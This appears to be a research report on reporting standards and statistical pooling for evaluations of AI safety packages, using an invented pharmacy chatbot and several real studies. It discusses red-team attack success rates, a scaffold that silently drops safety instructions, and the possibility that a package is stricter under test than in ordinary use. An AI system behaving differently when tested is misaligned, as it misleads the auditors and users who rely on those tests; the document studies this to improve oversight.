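The closest fit is STREAM, a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Readers give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, three of which directly concern the safety package. The report must identify the model version tested and say whether it was the one released. It must list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to bypass them. It must also give results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, or say that nobody ran such tests.

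STREAM is meant to reveal what a model can do, so it treats safeguards mainly as something that could hide a dangerous ability. One of its example answers lists refusal training, a keyword filter, and "unlearning" (training intended to remove dangerous knowledge). The answer doesn't give the filter's version or strictness, or the order in which the safeguards act. No STREAM criterion covers harmless requests that the safeguards block.

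*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people's access to an AI system, and these are stronger on the comparator. Researchers should justify the control condition, which could be no tool, a dummy interface, a different tool or standard practice. They should also track what participants actually used, and look for harms in both groups with the same instruments. A well-scoped claim includes much more than "attack success fell to 5%". It gives the population and task, what the researchers assigned, the comparator, the outcome, the period, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and how far the result generalises.

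The trials measure human performance, but most of these requirements would also suit a safety package. The equivalent of tracking what participants used would be checking which safeguards ran.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and makes ten recommendations, mostly about the tests and what their scores mean. It asks benchmark designers to state which risks a test leaves out. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified the risks they dealt with, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

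One recommendation is to weight each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Yu and colleagues apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.9% were about sexual content. The formula gives roughly one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a far larger difference than the one between the refusal rates.

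However, two of the published results don't match the formula. For violence and extremism, the table gives 1.15%, but the refusal rate and prevalence beside it imply 0.15%. For sexual content, it gives 0.12% instead of 0.90%. The table therefore makes the wrong category look like the largest source of exposure. Readers can correct these errors only because Yu and colleagues published the inputs as well as the results, which is a good reason to require both.

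Gringras proposes a scorecard built around a table of safety rates, with a row for each property, such as bias or truthfulness, and a column for each deployment. A "methodology stamp" records whether the testers registered their plans in advance, blinded the scoring, checked it against a second judge and tried alternative analyses. The scorecard also gives the number needed to harm, which is the average number of requests a deployment handles for each additional unsafe answer, compared with asking the model directly.

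There is deliberately no overall score. Gringras estimated how reliably a composite score would distinguish between models if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the composite could distinguish between models quite reliably or not at all.

The table of rates is the best part of the scorecard, because it would have shown that map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. The number needed to harm is less helpful because its formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction, so Llama 4's gain of 18.8 points and an equal loss would both give about 5. The check on the judge is also limited. Gringras's two AI judges agreed on 94.7% of the answers they both scored, but they could make the same mistakes, and one overall figure doesn't show whether a judge's error rates differ between systems.

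Official guidance covers safeguards least of all. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The center expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests later. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, built on the draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends checking automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. That check would also help in tests of safeguards, but the document explicitly excludes those tests, along with tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

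A report on a package needs to state the version, strictness and order of each safeguard and the rate of false refusals. It also needs evidence that the safeguards ran, because a developer can switch on a component that then has no effect. In a pilot by Gringras, one scaffold replaced the system prompt with its own instructions on each further call to the model, so any safety instructions in the original prompt would have been lost. Gringras recommends that auditors measure how many of the safety instructions reach each call.

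### A specification filled in

The specification below combines these standards and adds the missing details. No standards body has adopted it, and the company, the package and all the figures are invented.

A pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The company doesn't want it to help people obtain prescription drugs by fraud or misuse them, but it does want the assistant to answer a parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. It has updated its safety package from version 3.1 to version 3.2, with a new system prompt and a new output classifier. The components appear in the order in which they act:

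| Component and version | Function | Setting | Active in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account rules, v4 | Suspend accounts that keep triggering the classifiers | Three flags in a day | No, testers' accounts were exempt |
| Input classifier, v5 | Stops requests for help with fraud or misuse | Flags 1% of harmless questions | Yes, according to the logs |
| System prompt, v12 (new) | Tells the model when to refer people to a pharmacist | Same text in both languages, translated | Yes, present in every logged call |
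| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Part of the model | Yes |
| Output classifier, v3 (new) | Stops answers that would help with fraud or misuse | Flags 2% of harmless answers | Yes, according to the logs |
| Fallback message, v2 | Gives a pharmacist's phone number | Follows every block | Yes |
| Offline monitoring, v2 | Lets staff review flagged conversations | Next working day | No, the test ended first |

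The rest of the specification describes the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1 of a supplier's model, the same for both packages |
| Interface | The chain's phone app, without web search |
| Users and languages | Adult customers with an account, in English and Polish |
| Comparator | Package 3.1, with the same goals, tries and preparation time for attackers |
| Attack test | 400 harmful goals, half in each language, with ten tries at each |
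| Counting rule | A goal counts as achieved if any of the ten answers gives real help; a fallback message counts as no help |
| Judge | A named version of an AI model, following rules written by two pharmacists |
| Judge's error rates | For 3.1, it detects 90% of achieved goals and wrongly counts 5% of the others; for 3.2, 80% and 5% |
| Source of the error rates | 300 further goals per package, labelled by hand (50 achieved, 250 not) |
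| Attack success | 22.0% for 3.1 and 12.5% for 3.2 as judged; 20% and 10% after correction |
| False refusals | 4% for 3.1 and 7% for 3.2, on 1,000 harmless questions |
| False refusals of 3.2 by language | 5% in English, 9% in Polish |
| Dates | Tested March 2–13; released March 20; output classifier changed again April 8 |
| Not tested | Conversations of more than one question; other languages |

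The company could fairly claim that the update reduced attack success by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be about 2 to 18 points, assuming the two tests are independent and allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The tests don't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of the new classifier. Since account suspension was off, the measured attack success rates may be higher than a customer with a single account could achieve.

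The update also raises false refusals from 4% to 7%. Suppose 100,000 customers use the assistant and one in a thousand has a harmful goal. If the test rates apply to them, about 10 fewer people get harmful help, and about 3,000 more harmless questions go unanswered. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and whether people who get the fallback message call the pharmacist. Readers couldn't judge this tradeoff from a report that stated only that the update had halved attack success.

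The table gives each classifier's strictness as the share of harmless material it flags. People outside the company couldn't interpret a raw cut-off such as 0.62, and the same cut-off could be more or less strict in the next version of the classifier.

The dates show that the March figures predate the April change to the output classifier. Researchers often leave out dates. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers that tested language models, and only 18.4% of them gave an explicit evaluation date.

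The company should also publish a few requests and answers with their scores. STREAM requires at least one example, and reading examples can reveal scoring errors. In Gringras's small comparison of software toolkits, the scoring program sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" in a written answer for a multiple-choice option, which made one toolkit appear to score 48 points higher than another. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, after several alternative statistical analyses had failed to reveal it. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

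### Choosing the comparator

Package 3.2 has an attack success rate of 10%. Whether that is good depends on the comparator. Suppose the same attackers had also tested the model without safeguards and a rival chain's assistant:

| Comparator | Its attack success | Package 3.2 is | Decision this informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no safeguards | 60% | 50 points better | Whether the package is worth having |
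| Package 3.1 | 20% | 10 points better | Whether to release the update |
| A rival's assistant | 8% | 2 points worse | Which assistant to buy |

A comparison with no safeguards shows how much protection the whole package provides. As with Fable 5, the report must specify whether the unprotected model still has its refusal training. Removing that training can also damage the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. If the unprotected version is less competent, attackers get less useful help from it, and the package appears to prevent less harm than it does.

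For an update, the previous package is usually the right comparator, because the company would otherwise keep using it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) concerns AI in public services and leaves out technical benchmarks, but its advice on comparators applies here. It recommends describing the comparison group clearly and, if the comparison is with business as usual, documenting exactly what that involves before the new system arrives. For a safety package, that means keeping a working copy of the old version, which may be impossible once a supplier withdraws the model.

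Comparing each update only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If a company accepts any update that is at most 2 points worse than the last, five updates could make the package 10 points worse without failing any comparison. The company should compare new versions with a fixed older one from time to time.

A comparison with a rival is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the package, because the two assistants probably use different models. The comparison also has to be fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allowing testers to adapt their prompts to each model if they want to know what it can do. This suggests giving testers equal time to prepare attacks on each product. If they developed an attack against one assistant and reused it unchanged on the other, the second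 would look safer than it is.

The UK guidance also notes that because AI systems are digital, it is often possible to control who gets access and when. The pharmacy chain could give package 3.2 to a random half of its customers a month before the rest. This would measure false refusals on real questions with both packages in use at the same time, but it would reveal little about attacks. With 100,000 customers, each half would contain about 50 people with harmful goals, and we would expect 10 successes with the old package and 5 with the new one. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

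### Do reporting checklists work?

The most direct evidence comes from medical AI. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items on AI to the 37 in CONSORT 2010. A systematic review of 65 randomised trials published since then found that the median trial report complied with 90% of the items. But only 20% of the reports gave the algorithm's version, 42% said whether others could access the AI system or its code, and 31% provided access to the full trial protocol.

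A trial report could omit all three of these items and still comply with 48 of the 51, or 94%. A score that high would be very misleading for a safety package report that left out the version. STREAM's points have the same weakness if a reader just adds them up. It would be better to treat a few entries as essential, including the package version, the active components, the comparator and the counting rule, and to consider a report without them incomplete whatever else it contains.

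The review gives some evidence that using a checklist helps. The ten trials that reported using CONSORT-AI had a median compliance of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no reporting guideline. Careful authors may be more likely to use a checklist, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Only three of the 52 journals involved required or recommended CONSORT-AI. The two trials in journals that required it complied fully, but two trials are too few to show that a requirement works. Compliance showed no significant trend over time.

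More recent evidence is no stronger. Exercise trials for knee osteoarthritis described their treatments no better after the TIDieR checklist was published than before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research. Checklists probably make reports somewhat more complete when authors use them, but there is little evidence that they lead to better tests.

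### Secrecy, weekly changes and cost

Developers can reasonably object that a full specification would help attackers, but some details are more sensitive than others. Attackers can often find out that an assistant has a filter by using the assistant. They would learn much more from the wording of the filter's instructions, a list of topics on which it performs badly, or the requests that got past it.

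STREAM allows developers to withhold sensitive details from the public report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. A report on a safety package could have two tiers. The public would see each component's function and version, the comparator, the counting rule, the results and the dates. An auditor would also see the exact settings, the prompts, the logs and the successful attacks. If publishing a classifier's false-alarm rate were too risky, the developer could show it only to the auditor.

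The auditor's statement would have to be specific. An auditor could state, for example, that they had repeated 50 of the attacks, obtained similar results, and confirmed that the settings in the test matched those in the app on a given date. "We reviewed the safeguards" would give readers almost no information. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A package could similarly be stricter during a test than in ordinary use, and only somebody with access to the deployed system could rule that out.

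*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* divides transparency into four levels: researchers disclose what they did, share their materials, have an independent party verify them, and have others repeat the work. The first three levels are cumulative. A confidential audit would provide verification without public sharing, so readers would have to trust the auditor. They should therefore know who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the developer could veto the published statement.

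Another objection is that packages change too fast for a detailed report to stay accurate. The UK government recommends rapid evaluations to assess the immediate effects of changes, with comprehensive ones at regular intervals. A developer could keep a dated log of changes, run a small fixed set of attacks and harmless questions after each one, and repeat the full test every few months. It should decide beforehand which changes require a full test straight away, such as a new model, a new language or the removal of a component. An old report would still be accurate about the version it names, and the log would show how much the package had changed since then.

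Reporting takes less work than it appears to, because most entries in the specification record decisions that the company has already made. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of STREAM's criteria take only a few sentences to address, and they provide a three-page template. The measurements take more work. In the pharmacy example, hand-labelling 600 goals with ten answers each means reading up to 6,000 answers, or about 100 hours at one minute per answer. A large developer can easily spare that time, but a small company may not be able to.

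*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions against adopting only some of its guidelines, because a strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. That is a good reason not to leave entries out of a report, but a company can still write "not measured". If it does so for the judge's error rates, readers know to distrust small differences. STREAM similarly gives full credit on some criteria to a developer that explains why it didn't run a test.

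That leniency means a developer could explain away several missing tests and still earn a high score. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two published reports and clarified the wording based on the scorers' feedback. But STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly flawed test can satisfy it. The pharmacy chain could likewise fill in every row of its specification after choosing 400 goals that its classifiers already handled well. An auditor who could read the goals would have a good chance of noticing this.

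## How should results from several deployments be combined?

A company that completes a specification like the pharmacy chain's for every product will soon have several results for one safety package, and someone will ask for a single figure. Suppose a company adds a package to four products that use the same model. In each product, it measures how the package changes harmful responses, meaning the share of harmful requests that get real help. The results, in percentage points, all have a standard error of 2:

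| Deployment | Change in harmful responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | −12 | −16 to −8 |
| Coding assistant | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Customer service bot | −1 | −5 to +3 |
| API | +5 | +1 to +9 |

No product changed by close to the mean of −4.5, and the package probably made the API worse, even though the mean suggests a modest improvement.

### Four questions before pooling

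For health reviews, Higgins and colleagues base the choice of method on the purpose of the synthesis, how similar the studies are and how much detail they report, among other things. The sequence below applies similar considerations to safety packages, but it is inferred from health practice and is not an established procedure for AI.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the results share an estimand? | Rescore or rerun the tests; if that is impossible, tabulate without pooling | Go on |
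| Do the packages have the same functions? | Pool within groups of similar packages, or model the differences | Go on |
| Does the decision concern deployments that nobody has tested? | Report each result, with an average weighted by use if the decision covers them all | Go on |
| Are there enough results to estimate how much the effects vary? | Tabulate without an average, and test the new deployment | Pool, report a prediction interval and model the differences |

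Suppose the chat app's testers counted any success in ten tries, while the API's testers counted single answers. Weighting would not make the two results comparable, but the company could rescore the saved answers by one rule. Results that still measure different things belong in a table with a column for what each one measures. If the results measure the same thing but pooling is unwise for another reason, a forest plot can show each effect and its confidence interval on one scale without an overall average. Higgins and colleagues also describe the albatross plot, which needs only a P value, a sample size and the direction of the effect from each study. It can therefore include badly reported studies, but it shows less about the size of the effects.

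The second question matters if, say, the API's package has no system prompt. The API's bad result could then be due to the missing prompt, the different users or the different interface, and one result can't separate these explanations. Component models could in principle separate them, but they need far more than four results.

The width of the interval depends on the answer to the third question. If the company only wants to know how the package did on average across these four products, all the uncertainty comes from measuring each one, and the 95% interval for the mean is about −6.5 to −2.5. If it treats the four as examples of a wider group of deployments, it must also allow for the chance that a different four would have given different results. The interval then widens to about −12 to +3, or −17 to +8 when the calculation properly accounts for having only four results. NIST draws the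 same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider set they represent.

### What the company may conclude

The four results have a variance of 63. Measurement error accounts for 4 of this (the square of the standard error), and real differences between deployments account for the other 59, so their standard deviation, τ, is about 7.7. The 95% prediction interval for a fifth, comparable deployment runs from about −42 to +33 points, which is too wide to be a useful forecast.

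Much of that width comes from estimating τ with only four results. If a hundred deployments had the same mean and τ, the interval would be about −20 to +11. That still includes a large increase in harm, so the company should test a new product before relying on the package. The lower limit of −42 may also be impossible. If 30% of harmful requests succeeded before, the rate can't fall by more than 30 points. Analysts can avoid impossible limits by working with log odds instead of percentage points.

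The company has good reason to keep the package in the chat app and the coding assistant. In the API, it should look for the cause of the increase before leaving the package on. Blocked requests may be going to an older model that refuses less often. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the package had no effect anywhere, at least one of four tests would show an increase this large only about 2.5% of the time. The mean reduction of 4.5 points across the company's products is accurate, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge the API, where the test showed an increase.

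### Partial pooling

The company could give every deployment the overall mean, or take each result at face value. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which the estimate for a deployment is

mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (own result − mean)

Here s is the standard error of that deployment's result. The fraction in brackets is the share of the deployment's deviation from the mean that remains after the adjustment. In the example it is 59/63, or 94%, so the API's estimate moves only from +5 to +4.4 and the chat app's from −12 to −11.5. The four tests were precise compared with the differences between products, so there is little to gain from using one product's result to adjust another's.

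The adjustment is much larger when the tests are noisier. If each standard error were 6 instead of 2, the same four results would give a τ² of 27, and each deployment's estimate would keep 43% of its deviation from the mean. The API's estimate would then be about −0.4. That would be a reasonable best guess, since much of the apparent harm could be noise, but it would be weak evidence that the API was safe.

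Partial pooling is most useful when a company has many small deployments with little data on each. It is risky when one deployment differs for a known reason, because it pulls that deployment's estimate towards the estimates for deployments that don't share its problem. For example, an API without a system prompt should either be its own group or have a term in the model for the missing prompt.

### Hierarchical models for AI tests

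A hierarchical model applies partial pooling at several levels at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Test data are usually nested, with repeated answers to each question, questions within topics, and topics within broader domains. The software estimates the variation at each level and uses results from similar groups to steady the estimates for groups with few data. The institute's researchers recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points, which are common when an AI agent's attempt at one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

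They also criticise how developers use thresholds. If a company would treat 25% on a test as dangerous, it makes little sense to regard 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming. A Bayesian model gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. Suppose 12 of 50 answers are harmful. The observed rate is 24%, but if all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% is nearly half. The company would have to decide in advance how large a chance to accept.

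*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report, applies a related method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its statistical models separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On one set, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the other set, they answered each question less consistently, but their performance varied less between questions.

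The same distinction between variation across requests and variation across repeated attempts at one request matters for safety packages, because retrying helps attackers more when every request occasionally succeeds than when a few requests always succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these two sources of variation for AI agents, with levels for scenarios, instances of a scenario, and repeated runs.

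Test prompts may also resemble each other too closely to count as separate evidence. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group similar prompts and allow for the dependence within each group. For example, if 100 prompts consist of ten rewordings of each of ten requests, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they give only about as much information about the average as 18 independent prompts. On tests of resistance to attack, their method reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

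*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods and finds that those ignoring the nesting give biased estimates and can produce false differences between models. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical Bayesian model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the main alternative that accounted for nesting.

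These are good reasons to use hierarchical models, but the models don't fix a bad comparison, such as one between results from incompatible judges. With only four deployments, the estimate of τ also depends heavily on what the analysts assumed about it before seeing the data, so they should report how the conclusions change under other assumptions.

### Weighting by use and by severity

The mean of −4.5 gives the four products equal weight. To find the change in the total number of harmful responses, the company should weight each product by its share of harmful requests. Suppose half of these requests come through the API, 30% through the customer service bot, and 10% through each of the other two products. The weighted average is then zero, which means the package has moved harm from one product to another without reducing the total.

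Severity can change the answer again. Suppose the four products receive the same number of harmful requests, but a harmful response through the API does more damage because developers can automate its use. If it does over 4.6 times as much damage as a harmful response from the other products, the package increases total harm. Nobody can measure that ratio precisely, so the company should publish a range of weights and the ratio at which the conclusion changes.

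An average across kinds of harm needs the same care. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a model with downloadable weights, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over categories of harm and turns of conversation. With ten equally weighted categories, a model could refuse 88.9% of harmful requests on average while helping with every request in one category and about 1% of requests in the others. Whether that model was safe would depend on which category it always helped with.

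A worst case matters more than a mean when an attacker can choose where to attack. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a similar distinction between the help that AI gives determined bad actors and its average benefit to typical users. Attackers also care about how often they succeed, not about how much the package changed that rate. Suppose these are the rates before and after the company adds the package:

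| Deployment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 30% | 18% |
| Coding assistant | 25% | 15% |
| Customer service bot | 6% | 5% |
| API | 9% | 14% |

The package has its worst effect in the API, but the chat app is still the easiest product to attack. The company has to fix the API to stop the package doing harm, and improve the chat app to reduce what an attacker with access to all four products can achieve.

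The worst result in a large set is partly bad luck. If 20 deployments had the same true effect and each result had a standard error of 2 points, the worst result would on average be nearly 4 points worse than the true effect. Partial pooling corrects for some of this exaggeration. For a severe harm, retesting the worst few deployments is safer than relying on a statistical adjustment, which can also hide a real problem.

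### Composite scores

Gringras's estimate of how reliably a composite of several safety scores would distinguish between models was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A reliability coefficient of this kind has the form

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and E is the error variance, which shrinks as testers average over more benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate of 0.251 means that about a quarter of the variation in composite scores reflects lasting differences. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly twelve times as many test conditions, if they were independent and similar to the existing ones. If the true value were 0.879, the existing tests would already be good enough, but if it were zero, adding tests would not help.

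Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single composite to decide whether to release a model. That seems right, even though the study can't show that the true reliability is low. Even high reliability wouldn't be enough to justify using a composite this way, because testers could rank six models in the same order every time and all six could still be unsafe.

Composite scores of companies' policies raise a different problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to score the documents in which 12 AI companies describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any of the 12 achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

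| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The four figures in the last column average about 54%, so the parts seem to have equal weight. Without governance, the average would be about 47%. Neither weighting is wrong, but including governance lets a company raise its overall score by appointing a risk officer without improving its plans for identifying unknown risks, where most companies scored near zero.

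The 780 scores also provide much less evidence than 780 independent measurements would, because they come from 12 sets of documents and one research team. If the team read phrases such as "may consider" strictly, many scores would fall at once. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. A score of 34% therefore doesn't show that a company's safeguards stop twice as much harm as those of a company with 17%, and it can't be meaningfully averaged with an attack success rate.

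The detailed scores are more useful than the totals. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every pair. A regulator can learn from the detailed scores that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, or that none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own total.

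### Trials of AI help for novices

Some researchers measure harm by testing whether people with an AI model can do dangerous work they couldn't do otherwise. They call the difference "uplift". The results of the two largest recent studies of novices in biology seem to conflict.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomised 153 people to use the internet with or without AI models. The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

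| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, randomised | 10 who alternated between conditions; 47 in separate groups |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Eight sets of computer-based tasks |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Safeguards on |
| Models | Three companies' models, with two added during the trial | Several models, with one added halfway |
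| Main ratio, with AI to without | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Although the comparators match, these results shouldn't be pooled. Completing a long laboratory procedure and answering a question correctly are different outcomes, and a combined ratio would describe neither. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but these two studies differ in too many ways to establish it. The safeguards don't explain the gap, because the larger effect came from the study that had them turned on. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite the safeguards.

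The largest possible ratio is also smaller for easier tasks. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task couldn't exceed about 1.8 even if everyone with AI succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. They also suggest planning trials to detect a fivefold uplift, which is impossible on any task where more than 20% of people succeed without AI. A comparison across tasks should at least include both groups' success rates.

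Hong and colleagues pooled results within their trial, using a hierarchical model of the five tasks. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The estimate moved above 1 because only nine people had completed the sequence, so it relied mostly on the other tasks, where people with AI usually did somewhat better. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). This is a sensible way to use limited data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and the five tasks were steps in one workflow that they had selected. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

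A future trial might use a different comparator, testing a developer's new model against a rival's model instead of the internet alone. This would show whether releasing the new model adds to the help people can already get. It wouldn't estimate how much AI helps compared with no AI, so analysts couldn't pool its result with that of either of the two studies.

Neither study measured the effect of a safety package. To do so, researchers would need one group using the protected model, one using the same model unprotected, and preferably a third using only the internet. Comparing Zhang and colleagues' result, obtained with safeguards on, to Hong and colleagues', obtained with classifiers off, would lead to the absurd conclusion that safeguards make AI more helpful for dangerous work.

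A series of matching trials would be worth pooling. Suppose 6.6% of people complete the core sequence without AI, as in the laboratory trial. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, or four trials the size of that one. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes running such trials every six months. If the trials kept the same tasks and outcome, analysts could combine the internet-only groups and estimate how the effect changed with each generation of models, rather than averaging across generations, which would not describe any model in use.

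As a cheaper method between trials, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution, because its models had done very well on biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them gained little. A formula based on computer tasks could therefore overstate the danger in a laboratory, and one based on novices could understate how much experts are helped.

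### How far health methods transfer

A developer can usually repeat its own tests, whereas health reviewers rely on statistical models partly because they can't repeat other people's trials. If the API result is puzzling, the company can send the same requests to the API and the chat app with each component on and off, and may find the cause within days. It should do this before using a regression on four results to explain the difference. Human trials are harder to repeat because they take months and their participants can't start again as novices.

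Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, analysts have no reason to expect one deployment to do better than another. This assumption is harder to justify for AI than for medical trials. Trials in different hospitals at least involve different patients, but the company's four products share one model. A new jailbreak could therefore raise the failure rate in all of them at once, and testing a fifth product wouldn't reduce that risk. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes a related point about tests of agents, which combine a model and a scaffold. Results from ten scaffolds around one model may support a prediction about an eleventh scaffold, but they are little help in predicting how another model would perform.

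AI safety packages also change faster than drugs do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. Analysts can still use results from older versions by adding version as a level in a hierarchical model, so that those results count for more if past versions behaved alike and for less if they didn't. If developers changed the underlying AI model or removed a component, analysts would need to start again without the earlier results.

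Statistical models can't correct for test requests that don't resemble real use. The usual formulas treat the test requests as a random sample from a wider set, which red teamers' requests are not. Thousands of them can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong failure rate. A company that monitors its products could estimate ordinary failure rates from a random sample of real requests, if its privacy rules allow it. It would still need red teamers to test rare attacks.

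Adaptive attackers are the hardest problem for methods from health research. A prediction interval assumes that the next deployment will resemble earlier ones, but attackers look for one that differs. The closest parallel in health is antibiotic resistance, which doctors manage by continuing to test patient samples rather than by averaging old trials. For deliberate misuse, a company should base its decision on the weakest deployment an attacker can reach, and repeat its test attacks on that deployment whenever the package or known attack methods change.
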